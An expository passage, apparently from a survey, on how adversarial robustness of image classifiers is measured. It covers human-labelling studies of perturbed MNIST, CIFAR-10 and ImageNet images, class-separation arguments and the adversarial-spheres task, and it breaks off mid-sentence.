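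Suppose the true class is "yes" when two particular switches are both on, but the model answers "yes" only when those two and 18 others are all on. The prediction-change distance is 10, which makes the model look very robust. But the model almost always answers "no", so it is wrong about a quarter of the time, when the two switches that matter are both on. An attacker can make it wrong on other inputs by turning on whichever of those two switches are off. On average one of them is off, so the average distance to a true mistake is about 1. The corrupted-instance distance is about 7.75.

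The attacker in this example changes the true class but not the model's answer, so a search for changed answers can never find the mistake, however well it optimises. The example isn't contrived, because the textbook algorithm FIND-S produces overlong rules like this one for many true rules. FIND-S starts with a rule containing every switch and drops only those that a "yes" example rules out.

Classifiers can still be vulnerable under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues proved that for any task with n such switches and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n switches can raise the error rate to 50%. With 10,000 switches, that is 117. This happens because, in so many dimensions, even a small set of errors lies within a short distance of about half of all inputs. As Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge, images are not evenly distributed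 in this way, so the bound does not carry over to them.

### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and robustness?

Suggala and colleagues wanted to explain earlier results in which accuracy and robustness seemed to conflict. If two inputs that are close together have different true classes, an accurate classifier has to change its answer between them. Under the usual definitions, that change counts as a weakness, so the more accurate classifier looks less robust.

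They proved that the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears under their own definition. When the base classifier is the best possible one for the data, a classifier that minimises ordinary and adversarial error together is also a best possible classifier. Under the usual definition, this is true only if the data have a margin, meaning that the best classifier's answer almost never changes within the budget ε of an input. Without a margin, training that puts enough weight on robustness reduces accuracy.

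In a simulation illustrating the role of the margin, the inputs came from two squares separated by a gap of 2, so every input was at least 1 away from the line halfway between them. Each square had its own majority class, which made up 70% of its labels, so no classifier could get below 30% error. Linear models trained with L-infinity budgets of up to 1 reached 30% error. The error rose above 30% with larger budgets and a heavy weight on robustness.

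Many adversarial errors still count as true mistakes under the stricter definition. Suggala and colleagues constructed linear classifiers that are almost as accurate as possible, but that an attacker can make misclassify at least 95% of inputs without changing the base classifier's answer. Suppose, for example, that only a few input values carry information about the class, and that the base classifier is the best possible one, which uses only those values and is right 99.87% of the time. Another classifier also puts a weight of 0.01, positive or negative, on each of 10,000 uninformative values, which have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. It is still right 99.78% of the time. If an attacker moves every uninformative value by 0.18 in the worst direction, this classifier's output shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.18 = 18. Its outputs for the two classes average 9 and −9, so the shift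 reverses almost every answer. The base classifier doesn't use those 10,000 values, so its answers stay the same and nearly all the reversed answers are true mistakes.

### Three perturbations of the same length

The length of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether it changes the true class. Goodfellow's 2016 lecture gives three perturbations, each with an L2 length of 3.96. The first changes the class, the second is harmless noise and the third leaves no digit.

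Suppose that in all three cases a model still gives the answer that was correct for the original image. A benchmark based on changed answers records no error, but the model is wrong about the first image and right about the second. The third has no correct answer among the ten digits, so the error-region definition needs an extra label for "no digit". A model that can only output digits then gets that image wrong whatever it answers.

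The perturbation has the same length in all three cases, but it can be distributed across the pixels in very different ways. The square of 3.96 is about 15.7, so a perturbation of that length can turn about 16 pixels completely from black to white, which is enough to draw a short stroke. If it is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, it changes each by only 0.14 and adds a faint grain to the picture.

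Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a written version of a keynote lecture, gives a fuller comparison. It lists the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes under each norm, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The last row compares a 4 with the same 4 after adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel:

| Pair | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
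| 3 and 7, closest in L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 9, closest in L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9, closest in L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9, closest in L-infinity | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The original L-BFGS search minimises the L2 norm. Under L2, the noisy 4 is further from the clean 4 than three of the four pairs of different digits are from each other. Only under L-infinity is every change of class larger than the noise. Goodfellow uses this to discourage the use of L2 in particular, and adds that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples.

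The pair closest in L2 in the comparison also limits how robust an accurate model can score. A classifier that gets both images right has to change its answer somewhere on the straight line between them, so its smallest perturbations for the two images can't add up to more than the distance between them, 2.83. The least robust of the 2013 MNIST networks averaged about 1.6, and no classifier could reach that on both images without getting one of them wrong. Other pairs are farther apart, so the limit is looser for most digits.

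The table is stronger evidence against L2 than for L-infinity, because the closest pair in a collection gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that can alter an image's true class. Someone redrawing a 4 as a 9 might need to change each pixel by much less than 0.76, and a blend halfway between the closest pair is only 0.38 from each.

### Defining adversarial examples by the mistake

Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper, and by 2018 he preferred a definition that doesn't mention size. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". He draws three consequences from this wording:

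- The attacker doesn't have to start from a clean image or make a small change. Goodfellow counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, because he went out of his way to find a setting that would fool the model.
- The standard is correct behaviour, not human perception. People may be the best available judges of what a picture shows, but optical illusions fool them too.
- The attack can fail. If every adversarial example had to succeed, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%.

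On this view, a limit on the norm is a way to label attacked images without asking people to label each one, which is slow and expensive. Researchers copy the label of the clean image to every image within a distance ε of it. Goodfellow recommends making ε as large as possible while the class still stays the same, to test the model on as many inputs as possible. He calls it a common misconception that the perturbations should be imperceptible. A minimum-norm search has no ε, so it copies the original label to whatever distance it reaches, with no limit to mark where the label stops being valid.

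### Does an attacker need a small perturbation?

Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) adopt the same definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argue that the size of a perturbation has little to do with security. They classify attackers by what they are allowed to change, from those who must make an undetectable change, through those who only have to preserve some content or avoid suspicion, to those who can submit any input. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change but found no convincing example.

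Their examples show what limits attackers in practice. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognises the broadcast, because viewers will put up with it. The author of a malicious program can rewrite the code in any way that keeps it working. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

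In the first two cases, the attacker's purpose keeps the true class fixed. The video must still show the match and the program must still do harm, so if the detector changes its answer, that is a true mistake however much the attacker changed the input. Norms can't identify changes that preserve the true class. For example, shifting a photograph by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most images it is a large perturbation under any of the usual norms.

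Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences use a fixed-budget score. They say that, in principle, this score measures how likely a random input is to lie within ε of a misclassified one. That description is accurate only if the truth-proximity condition holds, meaning that the true class doesn't change within ε of an input.

This criticism is about claims of security. Researchers can still use small perturbations to study how models work, and Goodfellow defends norm limits for that purpose, as a clear and difficult toy problem for basic research. The criticism also affects which model someone should choose for a real system. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a stop-sign classifier that is more robust to imperceptible perturbations if it also makes more mistakes on ordinary stop signs.

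## What do people see in the perturbed images?

Researchers usually find the true class of a perturbed digit or photograph by asking people. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an early test on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Its attack could fool an ordinary network on about 97% of MNIST digits by changing at most 14.29% of the pixels, or 112 of 784. In one experiment, 203 participants classified 95% of 5,355 samples correctly. This suggests that when the attack changed the network's answer, the new answer was nearly always a true mistake.

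Later studies got different results when someone chose the pixels to change the class, or when the attacked model was robust.

### Changing the digit but not the model's answer

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, reversed the usual search. They first looked for small perturbations that change what people see, without using the attacked model, and then checked whether models' answers changed too. The smallest such perturbation has the size D from the previous section, with people's answers used as the true class.

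They made the images from MNIST digits as follows:

1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and the training digits from other classes.
2. Rotate those digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. Such changes rarely turn one digit into another.
3. Find the transformed digit that is closest to the 8.
4. Under L0, group the pixels that differ strongly into clusters and copy only some of the clusters onto the 8. A network trained to generate digits picks the most convincing version. Under L-infinity, move every pixel towards the other digit by at most the budget ε.

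The successful L0 images differed from the originals in 25.9 pixels on average, and changing 20 pixels turned one 3 into a 5. In Goodfellow's comparison of unaltered MNIST digits, the closest pair from different classes differed in 63 pixels. Changing a digit's true class can therefore take far fewer pixels than that comparison suggested.

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An altered digit counted as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand within the L-infinity budgets. Tramèr and colleagues give these results:

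| Images | Class changed, according to people |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| L0 | 55% |
| L-infinity, 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4, by hand | 88% |

(The published counts are inconsistent. The 2019 text gives 48 changed digits for L0 and 14 for L-infinity, while its table gives 55% and 21%. The 2020 text lists 55 changed, 34 unchanged and 18 undecided digits out of 100, which adds up to 107. Most likely 48 and 14 follow the 70% rule, and 55 and 21 count every digit for which a new label got the most votes.)

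If the hand-edited digits are typical, the true class of roughly 88% of MNIST digits can change within an L-infinity distance of 0.4. A perfect classifier would change its answer on all of those, so its robust accuracy at 0.4, counted in the usual way, could not exceed about 12%. The network that Tjeng and colleagues measured exactly had 51% robust accuracy at that distance, so it must give wrong answers near many digits on which the benchmark counts it as robust.

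### How often did robust models agree with people?

Tramèr and colleagues then showed the successful images to six models and counted how often each gave the new label that people had chosen:

| Model | L0 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Sparse defence for L0 | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 56% | 0% | 16% |
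| Adversarial training, L2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

(ABS, or analysis by synthesis, is a defence for MNIST, and Binary-ABS is a version that first turns every pixel black or white.)

Every robust model agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. But the percentages for 0.3 come from about 21 images, so 33% is only seven images. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues used a different baseline, which agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images and none of the L-infinity ones. Two of the robust models did slightly better than this baseline under L0, and none did worse under L-infinity.

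Another experiment from 2020 gives better evidence, because it varied only the strength of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues trained models against L-infinity perturbations, with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the model's labels for the altered digits matched the labels people gave.

They also tested a certified defence, which is proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits for every perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic images made within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers only agreement with the unperturbed digit's label, which can differ from the label people give the perturbed image.

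A simple classifier shows how a model can be this insensitive. Suppose it first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. A black pixel can then rise to 0.49 without any effect, so the model is very robust under L-infinity. But if someone draws the missing strokes of a 4 over a 1 in grey pixels of value 0.49, people see a 4, while the rounded image doesn't change and the classifier still outputs "1".

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are clean and uniform. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8. Yet in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and perturbations of 0.4 don't change it much. A model can score well with such features although people would never rely on them. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the robust models agree with people more often, but those trained with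 large budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

The pattern may not hold for every kind of insensitivity. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes photographs altered as much as possible while a network's internal response stayed the same. People recognised these images better when they came from an L2-robust network than when they came from a standard one. This counts against the idea that robust training always makes a model insensitive to what people see. It doesn't contradict the MNIST results, because the study did not keep the changes within a small norm.

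### Attacked photographs that no longer match their labels

An ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 produced class-changing perturbations as a by-product, whereas researchers had to search for them on MNIST. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the network that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Under this attack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. These included about 630 that it misclassified even without an attack, when its accuracy was 93.68%.

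Three members of the research team classified all 2,629 attacked images, and then the clean versions. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They worked at home or in the office over several days. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, also classified the attacked images.

On average, people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. People's accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions, and fell by at least 21% for each person. If they had classified the other 7,371 images perfectly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%.

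Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class, as when an image of a horse had come to look like a dog. The others showed no clear object.

The figure of 727 could be too low or too high. One confident correct answer was enough to make an image valid, even if everyone else saw something different, which keeps the number down. But the judges also missed more than a tenth of the clean versions, so some of the 727 were probably hard to recognise before the attack. All three judges knew CIFAR-10 well and belonged to the team whose hypothesis they were testing. Bartoldson and colleagues name the small number of judges as a limitation and put some of the images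 online as a quiz.

There is also informal evidence from CIFAR-100. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing an audience two images attacked at 8/255 and asking them to choose from a short list of classes. Most mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had. Two images are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

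### The highest reachable score

If the 727 images really have lost their class, this benchmark would mark a perfect classifier wrong on all of them, as with the altered MNIST digits. The classifier could score at most 92.7%, apart from lucky guesses.

The real ceiling may be lower, because the attack searched only for images that fool one particular network. Some of the 7,371 images on which it failed may also have class-changing perturbations within the budget that nobody looked for. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that 90.46% isn't people's own robust accuracy. An attack designed to fool people might succeed more often.

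They reached a similar limit using another method. From the results of many training runs, they estimated how robust accuracy grows with model size and with the amount and quality of training data. The fitted curve levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. The agreement with the human figure is suggestive, but both numbers are rough, because the 90% is a long extrapolation and the human figure assumes perfect answers on images that nobody labelled.

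One remedy is to drop the invalid images. On the remaining 9,273, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The list of invalid images should also be somewhat useful for other models, because whether a small perturbation can change an image's class doesn't depend on the model under test. But the list contains only the cases that an attack on one network found.

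A minimum-norm score has no such ceiling, because it keeps rising when a model still gives the original label after the perturbation has made that label wrong. For robust models, much of the score comes from large perturbations. Bartoldson's network withstood AutoAttack at 8/255 on nearly three quarters of the images, so the smallest adversarial perturbations for those images are probably larger than any the three judges saw. Mura and colleagues found a median distance of 0.053, or about 13.5/255, in their comparison on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on that dataset.

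However, a fixed-budget attack gains nothing by stopping early, so it can use the full 8/255 and push an image far into the wrong class, while a minimum-norm attack stops at the model's decision boundary. For the images that AutoAttack did get the model to misclassify, the smallest adversarial perturbation would therefore be smaller than AutoAttack's and would more often leave the true class unchanged.

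### Perturbations from standard and robust networks

Perturbations of the same size can affect people very differently, depending on which network guided them. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this by showing ImageNet photographs to 119 Mechanical Turk participants. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants then chose among nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The perturbations had L2 lengths of up to 30, which for images of this size means a root-mean-square change of about 20 brightness steps out of 255. Random perturbations of that length don't affect what people see, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance.

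Perturbations from a standard network hardly changed people's answers. With perturbations of length 30 from a network adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Perturbations could also steer people towards a chosen category. At length 30, participants picked the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

These results help explain the 2013 assumption that small perturbations don't change the class. The AlexNet perturbations from that year were short, with an average L2 length of about 2.5, and because they came from a standard network, they pointed in directions that people barely respond to. Changing a robust network's prediction takes a longer perturbation, in a direction that also affects what people see.

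Gaziv and colleagues found that people typically needed about twice as strong a perturbation as a robust network did before their answers changed at the same rate. A minimum-norm search, which stops once the network's answer changes, would therefore usually stop before most people's answers change, at least for networks like this one. The factor of two is an average over many images, so some perturbations would still change both the network's answer and most people's.

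### Small perturbations sway people too

If perturbations can fool people, a human judge who gives a perturbed image a new label may also be mistaken. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for such mistakes by limiting how long people saw each image. Their 38 participants saw an ImageNet photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns that cut off further processing, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. The perturbations had an L-infinity size of 32/255 and fooled an ensemble of ten networks, each with an added layer that imitates blurring in the human eye.

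People made more errors on the attacked images than on clean ones. To check that the perturbations hadn't merely made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation upside down. The flipped perturbations had the same size and texture but no longer lined up with the picture, and they caused fewer errors. In another test, neither option was correct. Participants might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attack's target more often than chance.

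Elsayed and colleagues ask whether they fooled people or changed the true class of the images. They answer that they fooled people, because someone with unlimited time generally still sees the original class. They therefore use judgments made without a time limit as the standard for judging hurried ones. They add that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better standard than human labels.

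Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 brightness steps out of 255. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, one was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants chose which looked more like a cat. In each of three such experiments, nearly 400 participants took part, and they chose the version that the networks predicted more often than the other.

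The effect was small. At a perturbation size of 2, people chose the version that matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the attack had not been designed for did so 85.3% of the time. When people classified single images, they made few errors even at a size of 16. At a size of 32, however, 50 participants choosing between cat and dog without a time limit made more errors on attacked images (13.5%) than on images with a flipped perturbation (8.9%).

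People are therefore good judges of small perturbations made for ordinary networks, provided they have time and answer a plain question about one image. Their judgments are less reliable for large perturbations made with robust networks. If the network and most people call a perturbed horse a dog, either the picture now shows a dog or the perturbation has fooled them both. More viewing time may not help to tell which has happened, because Bartoldson and colleagues set no time limit, and Gaziv and colleagues got similar results with viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

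### How the question affects the answer

The answers people are given to choose from can make them agree with models about adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, participants could reliably anticipate the labels that machines gave to many kinds of adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes what this means, because in its experiments the agreement was weak and varied a lot from person to person and from image to image. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses, based on features such as colour and on the small number of answers available. With better controls, it fell almost to chance.

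When people choose between only two classes, their answers can show that a perturbation shifts their judgments in some direction, but not that the image has changed class. To test for a change of class, experimenters need to let people choose from all the classes, and preferably also let them answer that the image shows none of them. Tramèr and colleagues include such a "garbage class" in their definitions, and their 70% rule has a similar effect because it leaves some digits undecided.

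Results from a two-way choice also depend on how researchers select the images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used four robust ImageNet classifiers and an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two disputed classes with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the classifiers predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The selection of pictures partly explains the classifiers' low scores. When two classifiers disagree and a person must choose between their answers, exactly one classifier matches that person, so the classifiers have to average about 50%. The result for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, is more informative. They agreed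 with individual participants 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between participants. The pictures were not made by small changes to a photograph, so they cannot show how large a perturbation must be to change the class.

What people see also depends on the kind of change. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a test in which six people classified photographs covered with geometric patterns that confused several models. The people were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. The patterns hid parts of the object but, unlike perturbations from robust networks, didn't add features of another one.

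### What human labels cost

Labelling images reliably requires many people. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), which proposes a way to rate how natural attacked images look, calls for ten ratings of each of 6,000 images, half of them unmodified. This requires at least 600 people for each combination of attack and model, and each person must first pass a colour blindness test.

Participants in the study of 1,008 generated pictures earned $12 an hour, and a session of about 20 minutes produced 168 usable answers. At that rate, collecting ten answers for each of 10,000 test images would take about 600 sessions and cost around $2,400, before any fees. Choosing among ten classes would probably take longer than choosing between two.

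Using a model as the judge would be cheaper but less reliable. GPT-4 recognised far fewer of the attacked CIFAR-10 images than people did. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports a similar gap in a harder task, naming the class of the original image from the perturbation alone. Testing people on every attack and setting was too expensive, so the researchers also used a network, VGG-16. VGG-16 identified the class correctly for 38% of the perturbations from each of two minimum-norm attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, and was much less accurate overall than people.

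A minimum-norm benchmark needs more labels than a fixed-budget one. Bartoldson and colleagues had to judge only the 2,629 images on which their network failed. A minimum-norm attack should succeed on every image, so someone would have to judge all 10,000. A different model or a stronger attack would produce a new set of images to label.

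## Can the true class be settled without asking people?

In most robustness tests, researchers don't ask people what a perturbed image shows. They assume that a small enough perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, so they keep the original image's label. Researchers have also measured how far apart the classes lie, invented tasks with a known labelling rule, and used a second model to determine the class.

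### Staying below a size limit

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, took their limits from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label "should stay the same" for every ordinary input. The usual limits are:

| Dataset | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (0.016) | – |

(The MNIST limits are those behind the robustness claims that Pintor and colleagues list for the models they attacked.)

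Goodfellow and Papernot explain that researchers use small limits on perturbation size because people agree that everything close enough to an image has the same class. This method still relies on human judgement, but people make that judgement once for a whole dataset rather than for each image. Goodfellow and Papernot also call the usual limits somewhat arbitrary and conservative, since the region in which the class stays the same is presumably larger and irregular in shape.

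A single limit on perturbation size can't fit such a region, and for some images it is too large. In the previous section, hand edits of at most 0.3 changed what people saw in 26% of MNIST digits, and the judges rejected 7.3% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of up to 0.3, but noise is a weak test of the limit because it isn't designed to turn one digit into another.

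A more basic problem is that a minimum-norm search has no size limit. If a model is robust at the usual limit, most of its smallest perturbations must be larger than that limit. The adversarially trained MNIST network that Pintor and colleagues call M2 kept 88.0% accuracy at 0.3 in the best evaluation they cite, so about 88% of its smallest perturbations are larger than 0.3. Most of those for the CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained are likewise larger than 8/255. For both networks, the median smallest perturbation is therefore beyond the range in which the true class is assumed to stay the same. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack with no size limit can succeed by turning the input into a real example of another class.

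One remedy is to cap every distance at the limit. For M2, 88% of the digits would then contribute 0.3, and the mean would lie between 0.264 and 0.3. Every more robust model would also fall in that narrow range. The capped score is easier to defend, but it discards the larger distances, which are the main information a minimum-norm benchmark adds to a fixed-budget one.

### Measuring the distance between classes

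If images of different classes are always far apart, a small perturbation might seem unable to turn one class into another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They searched four image collections for the closest such pairs under L-infinity:

| Dataset | Closest pair, one test and one training image | Closest pair, both from the training set | Perturbation limit in the study |
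|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The study's limits for MNIST and ImageNet are about a third of the usual ones, but every distance in the table is still more than twice the usual limit. The SVHN training figure leaves out three of the 73,257 images, because one picture appeared twice with different labels and another was extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

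Yang and colleagues then proved that r-separated data always allow a perfectly robust classifier, which gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an example is moved by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, because it started at least 2r away from them. The classifier's answer therefore can't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in current networks comes from the training methods and not from the data.

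This proves that a model can get a perfect score on such a benchmark, but not that a model with a perfect score is always right. The proof uses only the examples in the dataset, and the true class could change anywhere between them. In the one-input task from an earlier section, the true class changes from "negative" to "positive" at 0.5. Suppose the dataset has one negative example at 0.3 and one positive example at 0.9. They are 0.6 apart, so r is 0.3, and the nearest-class classifier switches at 0.6. At 0.55 the classifier wrongly answers "negative", but the benchmark counts this as correct because it copies the label from the example at 0.3.

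The same thing happens on MNIST. Half the smallest distance between classes in the training set is about 0.37, so the theorem covers perturbations of 0.3. But the hand edits of that size changed the class of about a quarter of the digits. The edited digits were not in the dataset, so no measurement of the dataset could have included them.

L-infinity also makes the separation look more informative than it is, because it measures only the largest difference in any one pixel. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so two digits that differ by a single stroke are nearly 1 apart. Two different drawings of a 4 are probably about as far apart.

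Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the whole distribution, so very similar images from different classes may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) describes their result as a minimum distance between any two real-world objects of different classes, which no measurement of a finite dataset can establish. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that a classifier can match the true rule wherever data occur and still be wrong where no data occur.

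Separation isn't universal either. *OCCAM* (2024) reports it for Tiny ImageNet under L1, L2 and L-infinity, using features that networks extracted from the images, and finds only four duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 images. But *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) finds nearly identical examples with different labels in five of 13 datasets, mostly those with yes/no features. In the worst case, separating the classes required removing 32% of the examples.

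Another idea is to give a perturbed image the label of the nearest example in the dataset. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) explains that this can fail even when the classes are well separated, because an example may be closer to an example from another class than to any from its own.

### Tasks with a known rule

An invented task can avoid the need to ask people, because its inventor defines the true class. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; first published as "Adversarial Spheres") uses two spheres with the same centre in 500-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Every input is a random point on one of the spheres, and the task is to identify which sphere it is on. The point's distance from the centre gives the correct answer.

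They also changed the attack so that it could not alter the true class. It takes small steps that raise the model's loss, as PGD does, but after each step it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre. The point stays on its sphere, so any change in the model's answer is a true mistake, and the attack stops at the first one.

A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs each, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new random points. Yet the attack found mistakes on the inner sphere at a mean L2 distance of only 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

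An ordinary minimum-norm search could not have distinguished this network from a perfect classifier. Suppose the perfect classifier switches its answer halfway between the spheres, at a radius of 1.15. From any point on the inner sphere, the search would move straight outwards and find a change of answer at a distance of 0.15, at a point that lies on neither sphere and so has no true class. For the flawed network, the mean distance would be at most 0.18, because the search could also find the mistakes on the sphere, so the flawed network might even score higher. When the search is restricted to the sphere, it finds mistakes at a mean distance of 0.18 for the flawed network and none for the perfect one.

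The nearest-example rule can also fail badly on the spheres. Two random points on the outer sphere are typically about 1.84 apart (1.3 × √2), while a random outer point and a random inner point are about 1.64 apart. As *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes, the rule therefore gives points on the outer sphere the wrong class, even though the two classes are never closer than 0.3.

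#### How can such an accurate model be so close to a mistake?

Gilmer and colleagues answered this with a simpler network, which can be checked exactly. It answers "inner" when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

where the z values are the input's coordinates after a rotation and the α values are weights that the network has learned. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, and on the outer sphere they add up to 1.69. The network is therefore perfect if every weight lies between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1.

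A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so weights that are too high and weights that are too low cancel out. But if one weight is 1.2, the inner point that lies entirely along that coordinate gives a sum of 1.2, and the network wrongly classifies it as "outer". An attack finds such points easily, while random sampling almost never does.

After the network trained on a million points, 325 of its 500 weights were outside the allowed range, yet its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. (A figure caption in the paper gives 394 weights and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹.) When the network instead got new points throughout training, all 500 weights ended up within the range. This proves it makes no mistakes on either sphere. Nobody can prove the same of a photograph classifier.

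#### What the spheres imply for images

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any model on this task. If the model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the mean distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, this gives 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 600,000. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if the errors are all packed around one pole, a region that covers 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator, and so comes close to most points.

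On the spheres, the only way to make a model much more robust is to make it more accurate, but that doesn't hold for MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away from a digit on average. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the mean distance to an error was only 1.3, so a network could be far more robust without a lower error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

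Known-rule tasks are therefore best for testing the benchmark itself. They can show whether a search finds true mistakes and whether a score ranks a perfect model above a faulty one, as the rules about switches did in an earlier section. But they can't be used to determine the true class of a natural input, such as a perturbed image of a horse.

### A second model as the judge

For photographs, the easiest substitute for a person is a second classifier. If the second classifier still gives the original label after the tested model's label has changed, the benchmark records a mistake. This is circular, because the benchmark is meant to test whether classifiers can be trusted on perturbed images, and this method already trusts the second classifier on them.

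The three models from the one-input task show the effect. Suppose that the judge has the same fault as model B and switches its answer at 0.4, although the true class changes at 0.5. For the test input 0.9, the verdicts are:

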